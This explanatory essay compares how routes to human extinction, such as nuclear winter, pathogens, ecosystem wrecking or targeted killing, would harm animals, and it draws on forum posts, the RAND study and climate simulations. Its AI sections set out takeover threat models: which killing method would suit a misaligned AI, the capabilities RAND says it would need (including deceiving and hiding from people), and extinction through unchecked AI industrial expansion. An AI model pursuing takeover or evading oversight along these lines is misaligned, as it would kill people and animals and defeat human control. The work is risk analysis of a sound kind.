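# How the route to human extinction determines collateral harm to animals

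## The question, the four routes and how harm is counted

Human extinction is the death of every living human being, whatever the cause. Most writing on it concerns people, and discusses how likely extinction is, how it might happen and how much would be lost. The effect on other animals depends heavily on how the humans die. A disease that infected only people could leave wild animals almost untouched, while years of darkness after a nuclear war could starve a great many animals as well as people.

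The journalist Alan Weisman relied on this contrast in *The World Without Us* (2007), a thought experiment about nature after people. He ruled out nuclear war, an asteroid and slow ecological ruin because each would also harm many other species. Instead, he imagined a virus specific to *Homo sapiens*, or some way to sterilise human sperm. Scientific American's *An Earth Without People* notes that Weisman never settles on the exact cause. He didn't need to for the book, as long as the cause affected only people. Few people have studied what the causes he ruled out would do to animals.

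The usual categories of catastrophe don't take harm to animals into account. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how artificial intelligence might bring down civilisation, separates recoverable disruption, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and human extinction. All four describe the condition of people, so the category of human extinction includes both cases where forest birds survive and cases where they die too.

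A *route* is the way humans die out. *Collateral harm* is harm to animals that is a by-product of killing humans rather than its purpose. Nobody has observed a human extinction, so all the evidence on collateral harm is indirect. It comes from sources such as climate simulations, fossils, wildlife epidemics and abandoned towns.

### The four routes

**Nuclear winter** is a run of dark, cold years after a large nuclear war. Burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where no rain washes it out. The soot blocks sunlight, so temperatures fall and plants grow less. Researchers measure the size of the event by the soot injection, which is the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere, in teragrams (1 Tg is a million tonnes). Animals would suffer from cold and hunger, since nearly all of them live, directly or through their prey, on net primary production,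 the plant matter that photosynthesis adds after the plants' own use. In an early assessment, Ehrlich and colleagues (1983) expected that plant growth could be severely restricted for a year or more, and thought a large fraction of the Earth's animal species might die out.

A **cross-species pathogen** is a disease agent that infects people and other animals. Its toll on animals depends on which species it can infect, called its host range, and how deadly it is in each. A virus lethal to most mammals would do far more collateral harm than one that killed people but caused only mild illness in a few kinds of bat. The extreme case is mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life, because the defences of very many species might fail against them at once.

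**Deliberate ecosystem disruption** kills people by making their environment unliveable, for example through extreme heating or an organism that spreads unchecked. The environmental damage is intentional, but people are the target, so the anim deaths are still collateral harm. Of the four routes, this one probably gives land animals the least chance of survival. People live in almost every climate, store food and build shelters, so conditions bad enough to kill all of them would presumably kill most large land animals first. Deep-sea animals might fare better.

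**Quiet targeted extinction** is a killing or sterilisation that affects only people and leaves ecosystems and buildings intact. Whether people are killed or sterilised makes little immediate difference to wild animals, but a large difference to animals in human care. A sudden killing would leave hens in their sheds with nobody to feed them, while sterilisation would give the last generation of farmers decades to breed fewer hens.

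The routes could also combine. Writers disagree about whether any one of them could kill everyone, so somebody trying to do so might use several. Routes could also combine by accident. For example, states collapsing under an epidemic might start a nuclear war, which would add to the harm to animals. The tolls of two routes can't just be added together, because the second can kill only animals that survived the first. Suppose that cold kills 50% of a population and a pathogen kills 40% of the remainder. The combined toll is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70%, rather than 90%. If hunger and cold leave the survivors less able to fight off infection, the pathogen kills more than 40% of them and the combined toll exceeds 70%.

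### Four measures of harm

"Harm to animals" can refer to at least four quantities. *Species loss* is the share of species that die out. *Individuals killed* is the number of animals that die, regardless of species. *Suffering while dying* depends on how long each death takes and how much it hurts. *Lives that never occur* are the lives of animals that would have existed later if the catastrophe had not killed so many of their potential ancestors. A convenient unit for these is the animal-year, which is one animal alive for one year.

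Ecologists' standard measures do not correspond exactly to the four. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) defines biodiversity as the variety of life forms and biomass as the total mass of living organisms. Neither is a count of animals. An elephant weighs about as much as 250,000 house mice, so a loss of five tonnes of animal biomass could mean the death of one elephant or of 250,000 mice.

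The measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A group of islands has 100 animal species. Ninety are rare, with 1,000 animals each, and ten are common, with a million each. In the first catastrophe, a famine, 40 of the rare species starve to extinction over 30 days, and no other animals ever replace them. In the second, a freeze kills 60% of each common species within an hour, but no species goes extinct, and numbers recover at a steady rate over five years.

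| Measure | Famine | Freeze | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost | 40 | 0 | Famine |
| Individuals killed | 40,000 | 6,000,000 | Freeze |
| Time spent dying (animal-days) | 1,200,000 | 250,000 | Famine |
| Missing animal-years, first 100 years | 4 million | 15 million | Freeze |
| Missing animal-years, first 1,000 years | 40 million | 15 million | Famine |

The last two rows differ only in how far ahead one looks. The famine leaves a permanent gap of 40,000 animals, which overtakes the freeze's temporary gap after 375 years. It would never do so if other species moved into the empty habitat, as they often do in nature. (The third row also assumes that an hour of freezing is as bad as an hour of starving, which is a guess even for this example.)

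Another difficulty with missing animal-years is that not everyone regards them as a loss. Many wild animals die young, of hunger, disease or predation, and someone who thinks their lives contain more suffering than anything else will count a missing animal-year as a gain. The other measures don't have this ambiguity, although people disagree about how much each matters.

### The parts of the toll, and a formula

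A catastrophe's toll on animals has three parts. The most obvious is deaths from the catastrophe itself: animals that freeze, sicken or overheat.

Another part of the toll is animals that die because people are gone. Farmed animals depend on people for feed, water and, in closed sheds, ventilation. In *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, a forum post from early 2025, JoA judges it very unlikely that domestic animals would continue in their present form. JoA expects predators to kill most of them, though dogs and horses might become more like their wild ancestors. These deaths would occur even on the quiet route, so no sudden human extinction is entirely harmless to animals.

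The remaining part is the long-run change in animal numbers. Farmers would breed no more livestock, and wild animals would have the land and sea to themselves. It is unclear whether there would then be more wild animals. JoA often hears from animal advocates that numbers would rise enormously, but cites a very cautious estimate by Brian Tomasik, who writes on wild-animal suffering, that humanity has reduced them by perhaps 5% or 10%. Several authors expect more large animals, but that need not mean more animals overall. Much of the long-run change would follow from the absence of people, whatever had killed them. That part cancels out when one compares routes, leaving the lasting damage peculiar to each route, such as a missing species or a hotter climate.

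One can put the three parts into a single sum. For each group of animals, take the standing population (the number alive at one moment), multiply it by the fraction killed, and multiply that by a weight for how bad each death is. Add up the results for all groups. Then add a term for the long run. In symbols, for a route *r*:

$$H_r=\sum_i N_i\, f_{i,r}\, w_{i,r} + L_r$$

$H_r$ is the total harm, $N_i$ is the standing population of group *i*, $f_{i,r}$ is the fraction of it that the route kills, $w_{i,r}$ is the weight of one such death, and $L_r$ is the long-run term. The fraction killed covers both deaths from the catastrophe and deaths because people are gone. If the catastrophe itself kills a fraction *d* of a group, and neglect then kills a fraction *g* of the survivors, then

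$$f=d+(1-d)\,g.$$

For caged hens, *g* may be close to 1, which would make *f* close to 1 on every sudden route, however gentle. For deep-sea fish, *g* is close to 0, so *f* depends almost entirely on *d*.

Most of the disagreement is about the weight *w*. It has to reflect how long and painful the death is, and whether animals of that kind can suffer at all. Giving insects a weight of zero removes most of the world's animals from the sum. JoA points out that the choice affects more than the size of the result: if only vertebrates and a few large invertebrates such as octopuses can suffer, the harm that people cause may dominate the comparison, but if mites and copepods (tiny crustaceans) can suffer too, nobody has good enough counts to say whether human extinction would raise or lower the total.

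Every animal dies eventually, and most small ones would have died within months anyway. One may therefore prefer *w* to measure only how much worse the death is than the one the animal would otherwise have had. This can make *w* small, or even negative if the animal would otherwise have died more slowly.

The long-run term adds up the yearly gap between the population that would have existed and the one that does, valuing each missing animal-year according to whether such lives are good or bad. It needs an end date, and the choice of date can determine the ranking, as with the islands. To avoid double counting, *L* must exclude the remaining years of life a dead animal lost if *w* already includes them.

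### What others have written

The literature on this subject is small and informal, and much of it is on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. In a question to other users, *(Where) Does animal x-risk fit?*, Robcraft (2023) observed that discussions of priorities cover both present suffering and long-term extinction risk for humans, but only present suffering for animals.

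The nearest thing to a formal treatment is a model that another user posted in 2023. It concerns wild animals only, and treats doom as a single event that removes all humans at a fixed date. Four variables then determine whether doom is good or bad for the animals:

- whether wild animals lead good lives, on balance, in a world without humans;
- whether humans, if they survive, make those lives better or worse;
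- whether the lives are good, on balance, in a world with humans;
- whether doom kills the animals.

If doom kills the animals, it is good for them if and only if their lives alongside humans would have been bad. If it spares them, it is good for them if and only if humans would have made things worse for them. Some combinations of answers are inconsistent, because lives that are good without humans and better with them cannot be bad with them. Twelve combinations remain, and doom is good for wild animals in six of them and bad in the other six. The model's author acknowledges that this count doesn't settle whether doom would be good for wild animals until someone assigns probabilities to the cases.

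The last variable is either "yes", meaning that every wild animal dies, or "no", meaning that their numbers stay roughly the same in the long term. The author grants that a mass death of animals would probably involve pain, but leaves the pain out because it might be no worse than the deaths those animals would have had otherwise, and because any extra pain would be negligible compared with the long-run effect. This is a fair simplification for judging whether doom is good or bad overall, provided the animals vanish for good, because the lives that never happen then outweigh everything else. If populations recover within a few decades, there is no such vast long-run effect, and the deaths may account for most of the harm.

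JoA, who found the 2023 model only after publishing, complained that writers tend to conflate human extinction with the extinction of all sentient life, or else turn to space colonisation and digital minds. When they do discuss animals after human extinction, they seldom say more than that wild-animal suffering will continue. JoA's own post, marked as a draft, aims to map the possible futures in more detail. But JoA groups biological catastrophe, nuclear war and a failed AI takeover together as events after which wild animals live on, and does not consider how many of them each would kill first.

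Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, gave JoA a chance to put the question to philosophers. How likely was it, JoA asked, that an existential catastrophe would wipe out all animal sentience on Earth? Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, replied with three toy catastrophes:

- a biological one that kills all humans and leaves animals mostly untouched;
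- an AI takeover in which the AI turns everything into something else;
- a loss of human control over the future in which people stay alive.

The last is not an extinction, and the other two are extremes in which either almost no animals die or all of them do. The list omits nuclear winter, which might kill a large fraction. MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, discussed the biological case, but he was interested in whether another species would evolve to build a technological civilisation, and the exchange did not return to the animals.

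Elsewhere in the same discussion, the participants pictured quite different events, though nobody remarked on the difference. MacAskill described an extinction that kills "most other mammals" along with people. Andreas Mogensen, also a philosopher at Oxford, expected a biological catastrophe to leave much of the rest of life unharmed, which is reasonable only if the pathogen infects few species.

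Later exchanges have mostly kept to the yes-or-no form. plex (2024), in *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?*, had already argued that a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its makers did not intend, would go on to take the sunlight and raw materials that living things need. plex put the chance that nature outlives a human extinction of this kind below 0.1%. In reply, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt guessed about 1%, and tens of percentage points if the AI killed most people but kept a few. These are personal judgments with no data behind them. They also concern what an AI does once the humans are dead, rather than the route to extinction. If it dismantles the planet, every route ends with the same number of dead animals, and only the timing and manner of their deaths vary.

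The same forum user, writing as Jo_ (2025), asked in *Poll* whether the next existential catastrophe was likelier than not to end all animal sentience. Replies ranged from "very unlikely" to an estimate of roughly 80% for an AI that kills all humans. One commenter leaned towards no because "all" is a very extreme word, but would definitely have said yes to "over 98%". That commenter's "no" therefore doesn't distinguish a catastrophe that kills 98% of animals from one that kills none.

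More recent debate has moved to whether human survival is itself good for animals. According to a summary posted in the *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), Jim Buhler argued that there is no good reason to assume AI safety work helps animals, since saving humans also preserves factory farming. His argument compares a world with people to one without them, with little about how humans might go extinct.

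The yes-or-no variable in the 2023 model can have the same value for routes that harm animals very differently. Suppose there are a million wild animals. A quiet targeted extinction of humans kills none of them. A nuclear winter kills 900,000, mostly by hunger, and the population recovers at a steady rate over ten years, which adds up to 4.5 million missing animal-years. The variable is "no" in both cases because the population ends up at its normal size. It leaves out the fraction killed, the kinds of animal, the manner of death and the time to recovery, which are what distinguish one route from another.

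## Scenario studies of what could kill every human and what an AI would choose

The number of animals a catastrophe kills depends partly on its size, and one that ends humanity has to be very large. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) review the academic work on what could kill everyone in *Extinction of the human species*. They point out that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all people, in every environment they live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. If a few thousand people could revive the species, as the RAND researchers discussed below believe, the catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the about eight billion people alive.

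Smaller disasters are therefore a poor guide to how human extinction would harm animals. The review cites a model in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia kills over five billion people, more than any event in history, yet leaves around three billion alive. Any estimate of that war's harm to animals would describe a disaster that falls short of extinction.

If cold or heat killed every human, it would also kill at least most large land animals, because the last sheltered humans would outlive them. A disease could kill every human but infect few other species, so human extinction by disease would not imply a similar minimum animal toll.

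### The RAND study

RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to look for a counterexample involving nuclear war, disease or climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

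Vermeer's team expected nuclear war to be a cataclysm that some people would survive. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to strike everyone directly or to contaminate all the farmland. Even in the worst case, the resulting fires would send up less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease came closer to killing everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, far more than the species needs to recover. But the team thought a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The difficulty would be reaching communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. Vermeer's article calls this a plausible extinction threat, but the report itself, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), says only that the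 researchers could neither determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

Heat was the most dangerous of the three scenarios. Ordinary climate change, even if accelerated, would leave some places habitable, if only the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them would leave no refuge. The team described this as "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its own hypothesis, but found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

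The threat most capable of killing every human is also the one land animals are least likely to survive. It would also last longer. According to Scientific American, these gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, while the soot of a nuclear winter clears within years. If, for illustration, each event cut a population of *N* animals by 90% for as long as it lasted, ten years of darkness would result in a loss of 9*N* animal-years, and 500 years of heat would result in a loss of 450*N*.

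Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail without any one of them:

- an objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, though Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

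None of the scenarios on RAND's list could happen by accident, so in each one someone or something chooses the means. Although this conclusion is not in the study, the toll on animals then depends on what that actor wants and needs, as well as on what is physically possible.

The RAND study is limited to the three threats it examined. An AI much more capable than the researchers might use a weapon that nobody has thought of, and its effect on animals can't be predicted. In RAND's defence, nobody can calculate the effects of a weapon they can't describe, and the researchers never claimed that extinction was impossible.

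RAND's analysis also treats extinction as something an AI must accomplish while people are still in charge and resisting. Conquerors rarely kill a whole population to win power, because they only need to kill enough people to make the others give up. An AI that had already taken control could remove humanity afterwards, slowly and by any means, and the isolated villages that protect the species in RAND's analysis would only delay it. RAND set out to study extinction, which is different from losing power, but the order of events still matters a good deal for animals. An AI with no deadline could let people die out by having no children, which would harm few wild animals, or it could cover the planet in factories and kill people and animals together.

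### Other judgements of likelihood

The academic review agrees with RAND on most points, although it weighs published opinions and does not build scenarios of its own.

| Cause | RAND | ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Some people would probably survive | Unlikely to cause extinction directly |
| Natural disease | Societies have survived every past plague | Very unlikely to be the main cause |
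| Engineered disease | Plausible, cannot be ruled out | Estimates run from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 this century |
| Climate change from ordinary emissions | Not an extinction threat | Direct risk appears very low, but the worst cases are little studied |
| Extreme deliberate heating | A true extinction threat | Changing the Earth's environment appears only as something an AI might do |

Two of the review's findings apply to animals as well as people. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the species extinctions known to have occurred between 1500 and 2008, and it is hard for any pathogen to reach the last members of a scattered species. The isolation that protects remote villages would also protect remote herds. A cross-species pathogen could therefore kill an enormous number of animals but drive few species extinct.

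The other concerns ecological collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of the literature whose authors, Kareiva and Carranza, argue that civilisation would survive the loss of species unless something as extreme as the disappearance of 90% of biodiversity occurred. If they are right, anyone trying to kill people by wrecking ecosystems would have to destroy most of the living world merely to bring down civilisation, and presumably more to kill every human. The animal toll of that route would be close to total almost by definition. (Extreme heat is different, because it kills people directly as well as through what they eat.)

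Estimates of extinction risk vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures the review discusses, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, including a one in ten chance from misaligned AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports lower estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament, where people with a record of accurate predictions put the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* used these figures in October 2026, when it named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as the two threats on its list that might end humanity this century.

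A month earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Nobody can check such estimates against a record of past extinctions, and Axios quoted a comment dismissing them as "gut feeling". ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins are less dismissive, but say that scholars must "fumble in the dark".

Even perfect estimates of this sort would be of limited use for predicting harm to animals, because they mix the ways people could die with the causes of those deaths. They list engineered pandemics alongside AI, for example, though AI could cause such a pandemic, a nuclear war or global warming. The Lancet Commission's AI category explicitly includes biological weapons. Estimating the expected toll on animals requires the probability of each route given human extinction, which neither the surveys nor the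 tournament figures provide.

### Why a nuclear extinction needs a second catastrophe

If nuclear war would leave survivors, a human extinction that begins with one must also have another cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins expect a war to leave people much less able to cope with other threats, and think combinations of threats are generally the more realistic danger. According to the RAND report, a capable enemy might well use several methods together, and a disease would not need to be as close to universally lethal if a nuclear war accompanied it.

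The animal toll of the nuclear route is therefore the toll of a nuclear winter plus the toll of whatever kills the remaining people. Suppose a nuclear winter kills 60% of large wild mammals (an invented figure). If whatever then kills the human survivors kills no other animals, the toll stays at 60%. If it is a disease that also kills 30% of the remaining mammals, the toll rises to 72%. If it is extreme heat that kills 95% of them, the toll reaches 98%, little more than the 95% the heat would have killed without the winter.

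The human survivors of a nuclear winter would probably be few and scattered, so killing them might not require another worldwide disaster. If it didn't, the winter would cause nearly all the harm to animals. The survivors might also die without anyone deliberately killing them. The RAND report warns that the next natural catastrophe could wipe out a surviving population, even one large enough to recover, because it would be much more vulnerable. If a volcanic eruption killed the last people two centuries after the war, the animals that died in the eruption would have died in it even without the war, so their deaths shouldn't be counted as harm from the war.

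Climate simulations of nuclear war estimate the harm from the part of the extinction route that people might survive, so they give something like a minimum for the harm to animals. A war big enough to kill everyone through cold and hunger alone would need more soot than RAND thinks the world's arsenals could raise, and it would do more harm to animals than any war the two superpowers could fight.

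### Which route would suit an AI

AI researchers have warned of several ways AI could end humanity. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and, from a well-known thought experiment, an Earth transformed into paper clip factories. The disease might do animals almost no harm, while the transformation of Earth would kill them too. Nobody knows which of these scenarios a misaligned AI would bring about, or whether it would kill anyone, but the arguments that follow assume that it would.

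The harm to animals depends a good deal on why an AI would kill people. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an older forum post, gives the military case in one line: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" A footnote adds that people might build other AIs. Both reasons apply only to humans, since animals can't shut down a data centre or train a rival AI. An AI that killed for security would therefore have no motive to harm animals, and any harm to them would be a side effect of the weapon it used.

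The choice of weapon depends in turn on what the AI needs. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people now provide. In RAND's disease scenario, as quoted by The Sociable, the death of enough people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI currently depends on. An AI that understood this would wait until robots could maintain that infrastructure. By then it would depend on many power stations and factories, and a nuclear war would destroy many of them. Soot from the war would also reduce the output of its solar panels for years.

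Machines tolerate extreme heat much better than animals do. The maximum efficiency of any heat engine is 1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub>, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a power station with steam at 850 kelvin, a rise in the surrounding temperature from 15 °C to 35 °C lowers that limit from 66% to 64%. Cooling computers would take more energy, and storms and rising seas would damage coastal sites. These problems would be nuisances to an owner of power stations, but 20 °C of warming would be a disaster for almost every land animal. An AI with machinery to protect therefore has a strong reason to avoid nuclear war but a weaker one to avoid heating the planet.

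Disease and sterilisation would leave machinery intact. If the argument from infrastructure is right, they are the most likely choices, which would be good for wild animals if only people were affected. But an AI indifferent to living things would gain nothing from the extra requirement of sparing other species. It might accept a pathogen with a very wide host range, or even mirror bacteria, if that were the easiest thing to obtain.

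An AI indifferent to animals would have no reason to prefer such a pathogen either. It would choose on other grounds, such as speed and reliability, and any effect on animals would be incidental. Even if the AI targeted people and didn't care about animals, the pathogen could harm many other species or few. Evidence on how readily real pathogens cross between species is a better guide to that harm than the AI's motives.

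The AI might also have little choice of method. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would have more trouble securing power without doing so. A weak AI that thought it might be shut down next week might use whatever it could reach, including weapons that damaged its own supplies. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could kill many people before one succeeded. Animals might then go through several catastrophes before the one that killed every human.

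### If AI industry takes over the Earth

In the scenarios so far, the AI kills people on purpose. Greenblatt thinks extinction is more likely to happen because AIs in full control expand their industry until people can no longer live alongside it. The expansion might boil the oceans, or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. People would die as a by-product, much as animals do in the four routes, and most animals would die with them. The effects would resemble those of deliberate ecosystem disruption.

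It also seems to contradict RAND, which found extinction implausible unless an actor was seeking it, but the two start from different situations. RAND argued that nobody could unintentionally heat the planet enough to cause extinction, because they would have to hide the work from people who would stop it. An AI that has already taken over has nobody to hide from, so it could do the same damage without wanting anyone dead.

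Greenblatt, who calls the post a set of low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, guesses that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction within 300 years in about 25% of cases, and that on average about half of all people would die. The sources of the 25% are roughly these:

| What kills the last people | Chance, given an AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AIs that actively want people dead | 4% |
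| The takeover itself | 5% |

By these guesses, industry causes about three-fifths of the extinctions. Most of those would leave few wild animals, whatever weapons the AI had. Where the takeover itself killed everyone, the AI might still build factories later.

If they do, the means by which people died would hardly affect the long-run loss of animal life. For example, AI industry might wipe out whatever remains of a population of *N* wild animals 20 years after either a quiet human extinction that kills none of them or a nuclear winter that kills 90%. Over 1,000 years, the industry would remove 980*N* animal-years in both cases. If numbers never recovered in the 20-year interval, the winter would remove another 18*N*, less than 2% of the total.

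The number of deaths depends on whether the animal population recovers before the factories arrive. If it hasn't recovered, *N* animals die on either route, some sooner than others. If it has fully recovered, the factories kill *N* animals on top of the 0.9*N* that died in the winter. The nuclear route then kills almost twice as many, with most of the extra deaths from hunger and cold.

Industry could make the Earth too hot for animals without releasing any greenhouse gas, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People currently use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If industry released a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, about 600 times present energy use, the planet would warm by about 6 °C, and by more once ice melted and the air became more humid. Energy use that doubled every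 year would reach that level in just over nine years. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they would take up land.

Whether AIs would do this is disputed. They might not want rapid growth, or might dislike change. But if several AIs shared power and some wanted to expand, they would do so unless the others stopped them or all agreed on limits. Competition could also put any AI that left part of the planet alone at a disadvantage.

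The main counterargument is that sparing the Earth would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. Redwood Research's post estimates that preserving it would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that such AIs could eventually reach in space, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might do it. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 80% likely that a small motive would be enough to stop industry from killing most of them, which makes the chance of both around 70%. A reader of the post put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%.

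These figures are for saving people, and saving animals would take more resources. Keeping humans in a shelter while the oceans boil would take less than preserving the Earth, and keeping them only as digital copies of their brains might take a trillionth of the AIs' resources. An AI willing to do either of these, but not to preserve the Earth, would save humanity and let nearly every other animal die, which most discussions of AI and extinction would count as survival.

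In the debate below *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, another reader questioned whether slight caring would save anything. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly preferred an intact Earth might still use the resources needed to preserve it for something it preferred more, since a billionth of everything it could reach may be an entire galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up such a small share, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader thought this described humans better than it described AIs produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and rewards success.

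The same reader pointed out that if small motives count, odd ones do too, and gave examples including an AI that kills all humans to save the ecosystem. Such an AI would have good reason to choose a quiet method that targets only humans, and to keep its factories away from forests. Greenblatt, who had already allowed for AIs with a motive to kill people, replied that an AI could also keep humans alive with few resources while doing something that destroyed the Earth. That would kill the animals without causing human extinction.

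## Climate and ocean simulations of nuclear winter

Scientists have simulated the climate after a nuclear war since the early 1980s, mostly to find out what would happen to people. The simulations also help predict what would happen to animals, because they estimate how much light, warmth and plant growth would remain. The National Academies reviewed this research in 2025 at the request of the US Congress, but ran no simulations of their own and didn't match particular wars to particular outcomes. Most of the studies start from an assumed amount of soot injected into the atmosphere, so each result below holds only for the amount given with it.

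### From burning cities to starving animals

A nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings over a wide area. If there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a stationary mass fire that draws in air from all sides and sends it up in a single column. How long the smoke lasts depends greatly on its height, because rain and snow clear smoke that stays below the stratosphere in about a week. Soot can also rise by absorbing sunlight and heating the surrounding air, which carries it upward. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 climbed from 14 to 30 km in this way, according to the National Academies.

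Land under the soot cools within weeks. The sea cools much more slowly because winds and currents mix about the top 70 metres, and all of that water has to lose heat. Colder seas evaporate less, so less rain falls. Plants then have less light, a shorter growing season and, in many places, less water.

No simulation tracks how land animals would starve, but the rough order is easy to work out. Small warm-blooded plant-eaters carry little fat and would starve within days or weeks, while large ones might last for months. Predators and scavengers would eat well at first, because weak and dead animals would be easy to find, and would starve once the carcasses ran out. Animals that eat dead wood or fallen leaves would have food for longer, because the cold would kill plants and leave more for them to eat.

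Years after the war, survivors would face stronger ultraviolet light. Ozone in the stratosphere normally screens out most of the harmful ultraviolet, but soot heats the stratosphere, which makes the ozone break down faster. At first the soot itself blocks the ultraviolet, but it clears before the ozone recovers, and for a few years sunlight passes through a thinned ozone layer. In a simulation with 150 Tg of soot, global ozone losses grew to as much as 75%, and ultraviolet light at the surface rose by 10–20% from about the eighth year, for about four years. With only 5 Tg, there was less soot to block the light, so the increase came sooner. This increase was 5–10% and lasted two to six years.

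Blast, heat and radioactive fallout would kill animals as well, most heavily near the explosions. The committee's remit left out fallout, so its review can't show how much this would add. (Wildlife around Chernobyl provides some evidence on living with radiation, though not on surviving a war.)

### How dark, how cold and for how long

The most severe case is in *A New Ocean State After Nuclear War* (Harrison, Rohr and colleagues, 2022), which simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. The global average of light that plants can use fell by 60% in the following year, from 62 to 25 watts per square metre, and took about ten years to recover.

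For soot injections of 5 to 150 Tg, the National Academies give a peak cooling of 1 to 15 °C, about three years after the war. The top of that range is probably not a global annual average, because a curve the committee fitted to the simulations levels off at about 10 °C. By comparison, the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, one of the largest of the past century, cooled the world by 0.5 °C.

In small injections, each teragram (Tg) of soot lowers the global average temperature by roughly 0.27 °C. Each further teragram has less effect because it shades a surface that is already dim, so 150 Tg would cool the Earth by less than the 40 °C this rate implies.

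Global averages also hide regional differences. Land cools two to four times as much as the ocean, and the middles of continents cool more than the coasts. With 5 Tg of soot, the global average temperature drops by about 1.4 °C. For land between 30°N and 60°N, the National Academies gives a drop of 1.5 to 5 °C in summer and 2 to 8 °C in winter. A deer in Canada would therefore fare much worse than the global average suggests, and a lizard in Brazil somewhat better.

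The models disagree most about how long the soot would last. If *τ* is the time it takes for the soot to fall to 37% of its starting mass, the mass left after *t* years is roughly

$$M(t)=M_0\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

For the same 5 Tg injection, one model gives a *τ* of two to three years and another gives about eight. After five years, 14% of the soot remains if *τ* is 2.5 years, compared with 54% if it is eight. Animals that could survive the shorter winter on stored fat or as dormant eggs might not survive the longer one.

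### Plant growth in the ocean

Most sea animals' food chains begin with phytoplankton, microscopic algae that drift near the surface. Coupe and colleagues (2021) simulated six wars with soot injections from 5 to 150 Tg, using a combined model of the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land. In all but the smallest war, changes in the winds over the Pacific brought on an El Niño that lasted several years. During an El Niño, which also occurs naturally, the eastern Pacific warms and less of the cold, nutrient-rich water below reaches the surface.

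In these simulations, the wars warmed the eastern equatorial Pacific, which made plankton grow faster, but also reduced light and the supply of iron from deeper water, which slowed their growth. Light had the largest effect. The table gives the results for three of the wars, with growth in grams of carbon per square metre of sea per year.

| Soot injection | Usable light (W/m²) | Plankton growth (g) | Years until light recovers |
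|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 245 | – |
| 27.3 Tg | 62 | 185 | 6 |
| 46.8 Tg | 52 | 175 | 8 |
| 150 Tg | 35 | 125 | 10 |

Growth falls by 24%, 29% and 49%, roughly in line with the drop in light. This part of the ocean lies on the Equator, where the soot is thinnest once it has spread. Net primary production falls more in waters nearer the poles. Across the whole ocean, it drops by 3–20% with soot injections of 5 to 47 Tg, but in the normally productive northern parts of the Atlantic and Pacific, it drops by 25–50% with only 27 Tg.

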